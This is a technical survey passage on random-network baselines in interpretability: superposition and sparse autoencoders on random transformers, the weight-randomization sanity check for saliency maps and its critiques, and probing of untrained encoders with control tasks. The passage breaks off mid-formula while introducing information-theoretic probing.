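In a 12-layer random transformer, the final vectors for different random sequences had an average similarity of 0.46. With the attention layers removed it was 0.25, and with only attention it was about zero. Attention strengthens an existing contraction because averaging cancels what is distinctive about the tokens and keeps what they share. Even at 0.46, much of each vector is specific to its input. If the shared part is the same for every sequence and the rest is perpendicular to it, the shared part makes up 46% of the squared length,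 and a probe can cancel it with a constant term.

The shared direction depends on the random seed, and traces of it survive training, which let Li and colleagues identify the seed a trained model started from. Because a trained model shares these traces with its own initial checkpoint but not with a newly drawn random network, the two baselines may give different scores.

In many image networks, convolution has a similar effect. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the picture and records a weighted sum at each position. Any filter, including a random one, is the sum of a plain average and a remainder whose weights add up to zero. The remainder outputs zero on a patch of uniform brightness and usually a nonzero value at an edge. A random filter's output is therefore a distorted copy of the picture, with bright areas and edges still in place. Neighboring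 outputs also tend to be similar because their patches overlap.

Jarrett and colleagues found in 2009 that a linear combination of features from a random one-layer convolutional network performed about as well on vision tasks as a fully trained network, according to *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (Zhong and Andreas, 2024). Saxe and colleagues found in 2011 that training improved performance only slightly compared with changing the architecture.

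### Why superposition survives a random layer

For sparse autoencoders (SAEs), the question is whether random layers preserve superposition. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) defines a superposed representation as *y* = *Az*, where *z* lists the strength of each feature and the matrix *A* has fewer rows than columns. The columns of *A* are the feature directions. They can't all be perpendicular, so the features interfere with one another. An SAE can separate them only if most entries of *z* are zero or close to it.

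Heap and colleagues use the same model with some noise, *x* = *Dz* + *e*, where *D* holds the feature directions and *e* is Gaussian noise with covariance Σ. If a layer multiplies *x* by a matrix *W*, the result is

*Wx* = *W*(*Dz* + *e*) = (*WD*)*z* + *We*.

The list *z* is unchanged, so it is just as sparse. Each feature direction *d* has become *Wd*, and the noise now has covariance *W*Σ*W*ᵀ. An SAE with new decoder directions could in principle recover the same features. The derivation works for any *W*, so a random matrix preserves superposition just as a trained one does. Recovery could become harder if *W* brought two feature directions close together, but a wide random matrix roughly preserves angles as well as distances.

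This doesn't carry over exactly to non-linear layers. Doubling the input to a ReLU network without constant terms still doubles its output. If only one feature is active, its possible inputs form a ray from the origin, and the network maps that ray onto another ray. But when two features are active, the output is generally not the sum of what each would have produced alone.

### Preservation or amplification

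Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on both random and trained transformers and found that a language model could describe the latents about equally well in both cases. They offer two hypotheses. The input text may already be in superposition, and random layers may largely preserve that superposition. Alternatively, random layers may amplify sparse structure in their inputs, or perhaps even create it from dense inputs.

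Their first toy experiment gives some support to both preservation and amplification. They drew 10,000 samples of three features from a Lomax distribution. With their settings, half of all draws are below 1 but one in a hundred is above 99, so in many samples one feature is much larger than the other two. They used a random matrix to project the samples into two dimensions, where the points formed arms along the feature directions. The arms remained after the points passed through a random two-layer ReLU network with eight hidden units, as preservation predicts. Fewer points lay between the arms than before, which looks like amplification.

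In a second, larger experiment, Heap and colleagues generated data from 512 features in 256 dimensions, with an average of five active at once, and passed them through a random two-layer network. They did the same with dense Gaussian data of matching mean and standard deviation. On the original sparse data, SAEs with a suitable penalty and enough latents recovered the true features almost perfectly. The network's outputs have no known true features to compare against, so they varied the SAE's sparsity penalty and plotted explained variance against sparsity. If an SAE could reconstruct one dataset as well as another with less latent activity, they took this as a sign of more superposition in the first.

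The sparse data scored far better than the Gaussian data on this measure before passing through the random network, but the gap nearly closed afterward. Heap and colleagues conclude that random networks produce fairly sparse outputs whatever the input, which supports the amplification explanation.

Heap and colleagues then tried GloVe vectors, a widely used set of trained word embeddings. These beat their Gaussian controls by less than the artificial data had, and a random network improved the curves for both. They also applied the procedure to Pythia's embedding matrices, but published curves only for GloVe. The word-vector tests used one random seed, while the artificial-data tests used ten.

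The curves may be weaker evidence for amplification than they appear, because they can improve without any sparse features appearing. Random layers stretch some directions more than others. For example, multiplying by a random 256 × 1,024 matrix can leave some directions with about nine times the variance of others, even if the inputs varied equally in all directions. An SAE can then explain more of the variance by concentrating on the stretched directions. The Gaussian controls matched the inputs, so they can't rule this out. A better control would be Gaussian data with the same covariance as the network's outputs.

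The word-vector tests also ignore word frequency, since they include each word once, while "the" appears many times in the text a transformer processes. A token can be represented as a vector with a single 1 and zeros everywhere else, which is as sparse as *z* can be, and the embedding matrix then acts as *D*. This is true even if the embeddings are random, as long as each token keeps the same vector. Preservation could therefore explain why SAEs find describable latents in a transformer whose weights are all random, including its embeddings.

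Amplification explains the descriptions less well. A random network might produce sparse outputs from Gaussian noise, but the resulting latents would have no connection to words. Heap and colleagues' control with inconsistent embeddings scored near chance, which suggests that a stable link between tokens and vectors is necessary, though this isn't a clean test because the control kept the trained layers. Heap and colleagues leave open which mechanism dominates in random transformers. Their toy networks had no attention or residual connections, both of which affect how much of the input survives.

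### Training only the embeddings

Zhong and Andreas tested whether a transformer's random layers already contain useful computations. They froze the layers at their random initial values and trained only the token and position embeddings and the output layer, which turns the final vector into a prediction. The network had two layers and a width of 1,024. The tasks were addition modulo 199, finding the value that followed a given marker earlier in a sequence, adding ten-digit numbers, and judging whether parentheses balance.

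| Task | Everything trained | Embeddings and output layer trained | Output layer trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 100% | 100% | 0.4% |
| Finding a marked value | 100% | 100% | 17.7% |
| Ten-digit addition | 100% | 100% | 27.3% |
| Balancing parentheses | 92.3% | 100% | 92.3% |

These are median accuracies on test examples over ten runs. Random layers with trained embeddings did at least as well as trained layers on every task. These networks also showed some of the patterns that researchers have found in fully trained models. In modular addition, for example, the embeddings of the numbers formed a circle.

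Zhong and Andreas call their explanation of the result subspace selection. A wide random network computes many things in different low-dimensional parts of its activation space, and training the embeddings maps the inputs into a part where the computation happens to be useful. In modular addition, ten directions out of 1,024 accounted for 64% of the variance after the first random layer, compared with 22% in the fully trained network. The method needs a wide network, since a random network of width 16 got only 1.3% on modular addition. It also works poorly when a task needs many dimensions. When Zhong and Andreas trained the embeddings of random transformers to imitate another small transformer, the error rose sharply as the target's width increased from 12 to 16 to 32.

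Tasks that depend on storing information were harder too. On a test of memorizing arbitrary associations, the random transformer got 4.5% right and the fully trained one 80.5%. On simple children's stories, a random transformer of width 512 did only about as well as a fully trained one of width 32, and wrote sentences that were mostly grammatical but often made little sense.

The embeddings in these experiments have learned the task, so these networks are very different from fully random ones. The last column of the table is closer to a probe on a fully random network, because everything before the output layer is random. On modular addition, the output layer learned 47.9% of the training examples but did no better than guessing on new ones. It had enough features to memorize many answers, as Cover's count would suggest, but the random network hadn't computed the sum in a form that layer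 could use. The 92.3% on parentheses shows that a linear readout can still do well on some tasks.

Heap and colleagues also distinguish their random transformers from networks whose embeddings are trained around frozen random layers. Even when they kept Pythia's trained embeddings, they did not adjust them to make use of the random layers' computations. A network whose embeddings have adapted to its frozen random layers has learned the task, so it is a poor null model for the claim that a network has learned one. It is a better test of claims about what the layers learned, since any method that finds a learned algorithm in those frozen weights must be wrong.

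## Saliency maps and the weight-randomization test

A saliency method, which traces an image network's output back to the input pixels, can produce a recognizable image even if the network is untrained, because a random convolutional layer passes on a distorted copy of its input. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers and found that some popular saliency methods produced nearly the same map as before. Other researchers have since found flaws in how this test measures change, but it remains a routine check on new methods.

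### A map as a function of image and weights

A network with weights θ gives an image *x* a score *S*(*x*; θ) for a class such as "bird". A saliency map *E*(*x*; θ) gives each pixel a number. The simplest map is the gradient ∂*S*/∂*x*, which measures how fast the score changes as each pixel changes. For a linear model with two inputs, *S* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, the gradient map is (*w*₁, *w*₂), so changing the weights always changes the map.

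The weight-randomization test compares *E*(*x*; θ) with *E*(*x*; θ′), where θ′ is partly or wholly random. If a method gives the same map for all weights, the map depends only on the image. An engineer couldn't use it to find a fault in a network, because a faulty network and a sound one would produce the same map.

The table lists the main methods that Adebayo and colleagues tested, and what happened to the maps when they randomized the weights.

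| Method | How it makes the map | Result in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Slope of the class score at each pixel | Changed |
| Gradient × input | Gradient times the pixel's value | Signs changed, outline stayed |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients averaged between a blank image and the real one, times the difference between the two | Signs changed, outline stayed |
| Grad-CAM | Weighted sum of the last convolutional layer's activations, with weights taken from gradients | Changed |
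| Guided backpropagation | Gradient, with negative values set to zero at each ReLU on the way back | Almost unchanged |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM times guided backpropagation | Almost unchanged |

### The 2018 tests

Adebayo and colleagues used Inception v3, a network trained on the ImageNet photo collection, and smaller networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and clothing pictures (Fashion MNIST). They randomized Inception cumulatively in 17 steps, starting at the output and working toward the input. Randomizing single layers gave much the same results.

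They measured the similarity of two maps in four ways. Two were rank correlations, which compare the order of the pixels from least to most important, one keeping the plus and minus signs of the pixel values and the other ignoring them. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares small patches of the two maps, and the fourth compares the directions of edges. To calibrate the measures, they compared gradient maps of 50 ImageNet photographs with random noise, and all four scores were within 0.002 of zero.

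The maps from guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM showed no change in any of the networks, however many layers were random. In another example, a network estimated a child's age from a skeletal X-ray. Guided backpropagation produced virtually indistinguishable maps for the trained network and for one with entirely random weights.

Comparison with a network trained on shuffled labels separated the methods in a similar way. Gradient maps changed substantially, as did maps from SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a digit as positive evidence, even though the network had learned nothing general about digits.

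Gradient × input and integrated gradients were harder to judge. The outline of a bird remained visible after several steps of randomization, and the unsigned rank correlation stayed high, but the signed correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

An invented example shows how both can be true. A 100-pixel picture of a digit has 80 black pixels, whose value is zero, so gradient × input is zero at all 80, whatever the weights. Maps from two unrelated random networks can therefore differ only at the other 20 pixels. If signs are ignored, the black pixels tie for last place in both maps, and the expected rank correlation is about 0.98. If signs are kept, it is about zero, because each bright pixel is as likely to have opposite signs in the two maps as matching ones.

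The verdict on these methods therefore depends on whether the sign is meaningful. For integrated gradients it is, because the sign separates evidence for a class from evidence against it. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, cite a reply by Sundararajan and Taly, who found that integrated gradients passes the cumulative test when the signs are kept. A person looking at an unsigned heat map would still see the bird and could easily mistake it for the network's reasoning.

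### Why some maps look like edge detectors

An edge detector marks sharp changes in an image's brightness. It needs no network or training, yet Adebayo and colleagues found that its output closely resembled guided backpropagation maps. They traced the resemblance to convolution, using a network with one random filter, a ReLU, and a sum over all positions.

A one-dimensional version shows how it works. Each unit looks at three neighboring pixels and computes −0.9 times the left one, plus 0.6 times the middle one, plus 0.5 times the right one. The network applies the ReLU to each total and adds up the results. Now take a row of pixels with brightness

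5, 5, 5, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1.

In the flat areas, every unit's total is 0.2 times the brightness, so all the units are on, and each pixel's gradient is −0.9 + 0.6 + 0.5 = 0.2 in both the bright area and the dim one. At the drop in brightness, two units get totals of −1 and −3.4 and switch off. The gradients of the four nearest pixels become 1.1, 0.5, −0.9 and −0.3, so the edge stands out even though the weights are untrained. With this filter, the gradients would not show a rise from 1 to 5, but with many random filters in the layer, they would show both kinds of edge.

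The plain gradient also marks edges in such a small network, so this example doesn't explain why randomizing the weights of deep networks changes the plain gradient's map but not guided backpropagation's. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018) attributes the difference to guided backpropagation and a related method, DeconvNet, partly reconstructing the input image regardless of the network's decision.

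*When Explanations Lie* (2019) reports a related result for many methods that change the rules for passing a signal backward. These methods multiply the signal by a matrix at each layer, and over several layers the product of the matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1, which turns every starting signal into a multiple of the same vector. For example, multiplying (1, 0) five times by the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) gives (122, 121), while (0, 1) gives (121, 122). If the two starting signals stood for "cat" and "dog", their maps would be almost identical. Randomizing the top layers changes the starting signal, so it would hardly affect the map either.

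### Whether the task decides the result

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that trained and randomized networks may produce similar maps because of the choice of images. The digit is the only object in an MNIST image, so a trained network should use it, and a random network's output also depends mostly on it. Both maps could then be correct. ImageNet photographs have a milder version of this problem because they often show one centered object.

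The task is a confounder because it determines both what the trained network learns and which images the researcher tests. Yona and Greenfeld therefore compare the trained and random maps for each task separately, then average the differences over the tasks that could have produced the image. They include artificial tasks where a correct map should differ from a random network's.

In one experiment, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell whether a digit was whole. In another, they put two ImageNet pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and made the label depend only on the picture from a fixed group of five classes. They fine-tuned a network on these pairs to about 77% accuracy. In the examples they show, guided backpropagation and the plain gradient highlighted only the espresso for the fine-tuned network, but both pictures for a random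 network.

This refutes the strong claim that guided backpropagation never depends on what a network has learned. But for ordinary photographs, a user still can't tell from the map whether the network was trained. The evidence also consists of example maps judged by eye, without similarity scores. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test, even when done carefully, may be too weak to choose between methods, since both methods they tested pass.

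### What randomizing from the top leaves in place

Binder and colleagues object that the test randomizes weights from the output downward, which leaves the lower layers intact until the last steps. If those layers don't respond to a patch of still water in an image, no layer above them can. A faithful map should therefore leave the water blank both before and after the upper layers are randomized, which makes the two maps more similar.

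Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose a random unit receives two equally large groups of activations, and every activation in the first is at least ten times as large as any in the second. Binder and colleagues prove a bound on the chance that the second group outweighs a positive contribution from the first. For Gaussian weights it is

arctan(1/10) / π ≈ 0.03.

The result covers one unit, but their experiments show the same pattern in whole networks. When they randomized every layer above the twelfth in VGG-16, an older image network, the maps still followed the outline of a fish and the contours of fingers.

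Skip connections, the image-network equivalent of a transformer's residual stream, preserve even more. When Binder and colleagues randomized a single layer in ResNet-34, the network's scores for ImageNet's 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the original scores. Locally, such a network is roughly a sum *A*(*x*; θ′) + *B*(*x*), where only *A* depends on the random layer. If *B* dominates the output, a faithful saliency map should barely change.

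### Why noisy maps score well

The similarity measures have another problem, which was already visible in the 2018 calibration. Noise had almost no similarity to a real map, and in this test low similarity counts as success. SSIM contains the factor

(2σ_AB + *C*) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + *C*),

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two patches, σ_AB is their covariance, and *C* is a small constant. For unrelated noise the covariance is zero. With variances of 0.04 and a *C* of 0.0009, the factor is about 0.011, which is close to a perfect result for a map with no information in it.

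Suppose a method returns the same picture for all weights, plus fresh noise with three times the picture's variance. Two of its maps then have a correlation of 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25. This low correlation makes the method look sensitive to the weights, even though the picture never changes. Gradients in deep ReLU networks are noisy in a similar way, so noise may explain some of their success on the weight-randomization test in 2018.

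Binder and colleagues also compared the test with occlusion, which blurs the regions a map ranks highest and measures how far the network's class score falls. On 1,000 ImageNet images, guided backpropagation did substantially better than the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients, although it had ranked below them under randomization. Several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the output score among the units of each layer in turn, also did substantially better than those three methods.

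Occlusion tests are also biased. Blurring patches produces images unlike those the network trained on, as Binder and colleagues acknowledge. A map that marked the edges of the main object without using the network might also do well, because blurring the object usually lowers the score. Guided backpropagation could therefore find important regions well and still be poor evidence of what a particular network learned. Binder and colleagues accept that changing the weights should change the explanation, but they recommend using the weight-randomization test only to detect whether there is any effect, not to rank methods that pass.

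### Revised tests

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) tries to repair the test in two ways, one of which is Smooth MPRT (model parameter randomization test). It averages each map over 50 slightly perturbed copies of the image before comparing maps, and it randomizes the layers from the input upward. In the invented case above, averaging 50 independent draws would cut the noise variance from 3 to 0.06 and raise the correlation from 0.25 to about 0.94, which exposes the unchanging picture.

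On real networks, smoothing raised the similarity scores of gradient-based methods and hardly affected guided backpropagation, as the noise argument predicts. But the largest SSIM gap between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so the noise that smoothing removes accounts for a small part of the gap.

Efficient MPRT drops the comparison between maps. It randomizes the whole network and measures the relative rise in the map's complexity,

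*q* = [ξ(*ê*) − ξ(*e*)] / ξ(*e*),

where *e* and *ê* are the maps before and after, and ξ is the entropy of a histogram of the pixel scores. The idea is that a random network's output is less certain, so a faithful map should become more disordered. This version moved guided backpropagation above the gradient methods. However, a histogram ignores where the pixels are, so a map that shifted from a dog's face to the grass with the same set of values would get a score of zero.

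Hedström and colleagues also measured how reliably each test responded to small and large disturbances, on a scale from 0 to 1. Over 16 combinations of networks, datasets and saliency methods, the original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69 and the efficient one between 0.55 and 0.74. Neither is very reliable, and in some settings a map of random numbers ranked above Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad. All ten real methods, including guided backpropagation, changed at least somewhat under randomization. They therefore all passed by the yes-or-no standard that Binder and colleagues recommend, so that standard rules out very little.

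### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies mostly run the test on new methods and architectures, and their results still depend on the similarity measure. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), randomizing the last three layers of VGG-16 barely changed SplitLRP maps as measured by rank correlation (about 1.00) and edge direction (0.99), but SSIM fell to around 0.5. The study attributes the insensitivity to SplitLRP's non-negative weight matrices.

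*qZACH-ViT* (2026), a study of a transformer for medical images, reports a similar disagreement between similarity measures. After full randomization, the network's built-in map had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original. Yet the rank correlation between the two maps' patch scores was negative, and their top tenths of patches overlapped by 0.109, compared with 0.10 expected by chance. Cosine similarity is misleading for smooth maps with no negative values. For example, two unrelated maps, each with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.2, have an expected cosine similarity of about 1/1.04 ≈ 0.96.

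Some of the methods judged in 2018 have also performed differently in other settings. *GNN-VIEW* reports that integrated gradients did fairly well on a weather-forecasting network, both for 50 random targets and for the 50 with the largest forecasting errors. That test randomized all the weights at once and used no photographs, and either difference might explain the better result.

SmoothGrad did worse in *FedXCrop* (2026), a study of crop disease detection that used 40 images of apple leaves. After the classifier and the last feature block were randomized, its maps still had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the originals, compared with 0.37 for Grad-CAM. The study concludes that low-level image structure determines much of the SmoothGrad map. But the correlation fell to 0.32 when the next blocks were randomized too, and to 0.26 when the whole network was. If image structure alone determined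 the map, the correlation should have stayed near 0.8. Most of the similarity seems to have depended on learned weights in earlier layers, as Binder and colleagues would expect.

The most extensive recent comparison is by Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*. They compared a ResNet-50 trained from scratch with one that started from ImageNet weights. In each network, they replaced the weights of ten randomly chosen layers with random values and measured map change as one minus the absolute correlation between the saliency maps before and after. They also measured localization on the unaltered networks by selecting as many top-ranked pixels as the object contains and calculating the share that fell on the object. The figures below are for photographs of cats and dogs.

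| Method | Map change, from scratch | Map change, pretrained | Localization, from scratch | Localization, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.848 | 0.998 | 0.331 | 0.367 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.713 | 0.994 | 0.339 | 0.358 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.801 | 0.996 | 0.336 | 0.356 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.593 | 0.904 | 0.373 | 0.458 |
| Feature permutation | 0.857 | 0.986 | 0.328 | 0.372 |

GradientSHAP is a noisier variant of integrated gradients, and feature permutation swaps patches between images to see how the output changes. For every method, the pretrained network's maps depended more on its weights. The animals filled about 30% of the average picture, so a random ranking of pixels would get a localization score of about 0.30. The pretrained network's gradient maps located the animal only slightly better than chance, even though randomizing the weights changed them almost completely.

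Cedro and Chlebus conclude that pretraining makes explanations depend more on learned weights but does not consistently improve localization. Across three datasets and two types of network, pretraining was significantly better in 15 of 60 tests, training from scratch did as well or better in 15, and the other 30 showed no significant difference. The even split is due in large part to the second network, which was pretrained on chest X-rays and failed to converge on two of the datasets. For ResNet-50 alone, pretraining won 8 of the 12 significant comparisons. On the cat and dog photographs, the only images used for the randomization test, pretraining improved both sensitivity and localization. The near-chance scores in the table are therefore stronger evidence for separating sensitivity from localization than the count of wins is.

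Even those scores don't prove that the maps are wrong. A network that recognized cats partly by the sofas they sit on should get a map with bright pixels on the sofa, but the localization measure would penalize that map.

### Necessary but not sufficient

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls sensitivity to weights the bare minimum for an explanation method, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the randomization checks as necessary but not sufficient. Binder and colleagues' work suggests that an unchanged map counts against a method only when the randomization has changed how the network uses the image. If a skip connection has kept the output much the same, an unchanged map may be correct.

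Under that condition, a failure rules out the claim that the map shows what the network learned, because a map that stays the same when the network's computation changes can't show what distinguished the original network from the randomized one. The map may still usefully show the image's edges or the architecture's built-in biases.

Passing the test is much weaker evidence than failing it. A program that colored pixels at random, using the network's weights as the seed, would pass because its maps would change completely whenever the weights changed, yet those maps would explain nothing. Researchers can also design a method to pass. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modified gradient × input and LRP until the outline of the image largely disappeared under randomization. This removes a known defect but doesn't show that the network used the remaining pixels.

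Some papers still draw the stronger conclusion. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) found low similarity between a new model's maps before and after randomization, and took this to suggest that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". But maps that are noisy or highlight the wrong regions could also produce this result. Yona and Greenfeld's paired pictures test the claim better, because only one picture in each pair determines the label and the researcher knows which one the map should highlight.

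## Probe accuracy on trained and untrained networks

A probe's score can come from three sources: information already present in the input, something the network computed, and something the probe itself learned from its labeled examples. Part-of-speech tagging involves all three. The word "the" nearly always gets the same tag, so the word alone is enough to predict it. "Love" is a verb in "they love it" and a noun in "love is blind", so a network has to combine it with the words around it. A probe trained on a million tagged words can also memorize each word's usual tag, as long as it can tell the words apart.

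A lookup table that gives each word its most frequent part-of-speech tag is 89.9% accurate on newspaper text (Zhang and Bowman, 2018, *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*). Probes on good trained networks get about 97%, or 7 points more. Testing an untrained network shows how many of those points need training, but its score combines information already in the input with what the probe learned, and separating the two takes further controls.

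### Early results with untrained encoders

In 2018 most language networks were LSTMs, which read a sentence one word at a time and update a running state. In *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector*, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) used LSTMs to encode each sentence as a single vector, then trained probes to predict ten properties from these vectors, using 100,000 sentences for each property. Their untrained encoder had random layers on top of trained word embeddings. The table compares this encoder, on seven of the ten tasks, with an average of the word embeddings and with the same encoder trained to translate English into German.

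| Task | Averaged embeddings | Untrained encoder | Trained encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of 1,000 words the sentence contains | 91.6% | 88.8% | 56.0% |
| Tense of the main verb | 89.1% | 89.2% | 90.5% |
| Singular or plural subject | 82.1% | 85.8% | 90.9% |
| Top-level sentence structure | 68.1% | 71.8% | 82.2% |
| Depth of the parse tree | 37.1% | 46.2% | 52.3% |
| Whether two clauses were swapped | 54.8% | 68.3% | 76.2% |
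| Whether a word was replaced | 54.2% | 73.3% | 73.4% |

Training added almost nothing to probe accuracy on the main verb's tense, even though tense seems like a property of grammar. In 95.2% of the test sentences, the main verb's tense was also the most common tense in the sentence, so an average over the words was enough to predict it. Training helped more with sentence structure and clause order. It made the sentence's words much harder to recover, so a probe can also score lower on a trained network than on a random one because training has discarded information.

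In the last row, the untrained encoder did as well as the trained one and far better than averaged embeddings, which is odd because spotting a replaced word should take some knowledge of what makes sense. Conneau and colleagues took the untrained encoder's good scores as a sign that the architecture's built-in biases suit sentences. But in *No Training Required*, Wieting and Kiela (2019) got only 49.7% from a random LSTM on this task, which is no better than guessing, perhaps partly because they used a simpler probe. They also warn about padding, the filler that makes sentences in a batch equally long, because an earlier encoder of the same design had accidentally included it in its sentence vectors. The untrained encoder's 73.3% is therefore weak evidence that random layers can detect nonsense.

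In their main experiment, Wieting and Kiela measured how much trained encoders gain over random ones on ten practical tasks, such as classifying sentiment and matching paraphrases. They passed trained word embeddings through three kinds of random encoder and trained only a simple classifier on the output. The best random encoder on each task scored, on average, 1.7 points below InferSent, which was trained on labeled sentence pairs, and 0.4 points above SkipThought, which took about a month to train. The comparison slightly favors the random encoders because it uses the best of three for each task and because SkipThought used older word embeddings.

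They also found that, for a fair comparison, the baseline needs as many dimensions as the trained network. On classifying questions by type, averaged embeddings with 300 dimensions scored 81.5%, and a random projection to 4,096 dimensions scored 88.8%. InferSent, a trained network that also has 4,096 dimensions, scored 90.8%. Training seems to add 9.3 points when InferSent is compared with the averaged embeddings, but it adds only 2.0 over the random projection of the same size.

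Untrained encoders do well outside language too. In *How Architecture and Training Affect TPC Representations Across Experiments*, Wheeler, Kuchera and colleagues (2026) probed encoders for data from nuclear physics detectors, which record particle tracks as points in space with an electric charge. A small random encoder was already highly informative on several tasks. For some of these tasks, the physicists had labeled the data using each particle's range and energy. Both are fairly simple functions of the recorded points, so it isn't surprising that a random network preserved them.

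### The amount of probe training data

Zhang and Bowman randomized all the network's weights, including the word embeddings, and varied the number of labeled sentences used to train the probe. Their probes predicted part-of-speech tags and supertags, a set of 1,327 labels that describe a word's role in its sentence. The table gives the accuracy of probes on the first layer of an untrained LSTM and of a language model trained on 63 million sentences.

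| Task and share of probe data | Lookup table | Untrained | Trained | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tags, 100% | 89.9% | 93.7% | 96.7% | 3.0 |
| Tags, 10% | 88.6% | 90.5% | 96.0% | 5.5 |
| Tags, 1% | 81.8% | 74.5% | 94.8% | 20.3 |
| Supertags, 100% | 71.6% | 85.4% | 93.0% | 7.6 |
| Supertags, 10% | 68.3% | 77.0% | 90.1% | 13.1 |
| Supertags, 1% | 62.3% | 60.9% | 83.9% | 23.0 |

When the probe was trained on all the data, the untrained network was only 3 points behind the trained one on ordinary tags. With 1% of the data, about 500 sentences, the untrained network was 20 points behind and did worse than the lookup table. The gap in probe accuracy therefore depends on the size of the probe's training set as well as on the two networks.

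Zhang and Bowman suspected that a probe with plenty of data identifies the neighboring words from the activations and memorizes which tags go with which combinations. To test this, they trained probes to predict a nearby word from a single activation vector. Probes on the untrained networks were more accurate than probes on any trained network. The trained networks' advantage in tagging therefore can't come from making neighboring words easier to identify, and most likely comes from representing grammar.

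### Control tasks and selectivity

A control task, in which every word has an arbitrary label, measures more directly what the probe learns by itself. In the version for parts of speech by Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, "dog" might always be a preposition and "ran" always a number. The probe can only guess at words that weren't in its training data. Selectivity is

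selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

One experiment tested ELMo, a language model with two LSTM layers, and an untrained LSTM that read ELMo's trained word embeddings. It used a linear probe and an MLP probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units.

| Probe and network | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, untrained | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
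| Linear, ELMo layer 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, ELMo layer 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| MLP, untrained | 97.1% | 95.5% | 1.6 |
| MLP, ELMo layer 1 | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, ELMo layer 2 | 97.0% | 88.2% | 8.8 |

On part-of-speech tagging, ELMo's second layer and the untrained network differ little in probe accuracy but much more in selectivity. The second layer's accuracy is 0.3 points higher with a linear probe and 0.1 points lower with an MLP, while its selectivity with the linear probe is 10.8 points higher. Hewitt and Liang conclude that a probe on the untrained network relies on word identity, while a probe on the second layer can't do so as easily and must be using something that ELMo learned.

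This is a reasonable inference, but selectivity alone can mislead. Of the 10.8 points, 10.5 come from lower accuracy on the control task and only 0.3 from higher accuracy on the real one. A network that made words harder to tell apart could gain selectivity in the same way. If it got 90% on real tags and 55% on control tags, its selectivity would be 35, higher than ELMo's, although its accuracy on real tags would be lower than any in the table. The argument for ELMo works because its accuracy on real tags stayed high while its accuracy on control tags fell, so a paper needs to report both accuracies.

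The table also shows that selectivity depends heavily on the probe. The MLP was barely more accurate than the linear probe on real tags but far better at memorizing. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity on ELMo's first layer from 4.5 to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, which randomly disables units during training and was the usual way to restrain a probe, did not reliably improve selectivity.

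### Control tasks on a random network

The labels in a control task are random, so the network can't have stored them. If the probe alone were responsible for success on the task, accuracy would be about the same for any network. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) checked this in *Probing via Prompting*, using GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and a copy with random weights. They tested two ordinary probes and a prompting method, which places 200 trainable vectors before the text and has the frozen model predict the label as its next token.

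| Method | Real tags, trained | Control, trained | Real tags, random | Control, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28% | 74.48% | 13.14% | 7.66% |
| MLP probe | 94.01% | 69.58% | 47.89% | 45.71% |
| Linear probe | 89.56% | 48.75% | 38.84% | 35.76% |

Control accuracy fell for all three methods on the random network, and for prompting it fell almost to the 6.58% achieved by always predicting the most common label. Control accuracy therefore depends on the network as well as on the probe. In Hewitt and Liang's results, too, the same linear probe got between 65.2% and 75.7% on the control task, depending on the network.

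Prompting ranks last on selectivity but first on the random-network control, so it is hard to say which method is best. Its selectivity on the trained network is 19.8, compared with 40.8 for the linear probe. But it also has the lowest accuracy on the random network, which Li, Cotterell and Sachan take as a sign that prompting learns little by itself. An MLP probe got 47.89% on the same random network, so the network did contain some information about the tags. Li, Cotterell and Sachan suggest that the noise in a random network makes the prompt hard to train.

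Surprisingly, memorizing was also harder on the random network here, while Hewitt and Liang found it easier. One possible reason is that their untrained network kept trained word embeddings and this one did not. But Zhang and Bowman randomized the embeddings too, and their probes still got 93.7% on real tags. Another possible reason is that the GPT-2 probes went through their training data only once, which may not be enough to memorize thousands of random vectors. If so, training the probes for longer would raise the baseline and narrow the 46-point gap between the trained and random networks on real tags.

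### The information-theoretic objection

Hewitt and Liang asked whether a high score means that the network encodes grammar or that the probe learned the task. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, call this a false dichotomy. They define the goal of probing as estimating the mutual information between a tag *T* and an activation vector *R*,

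*I*(*T*; *R*) = *H*(*T*) − *H*(*T* | *R*),

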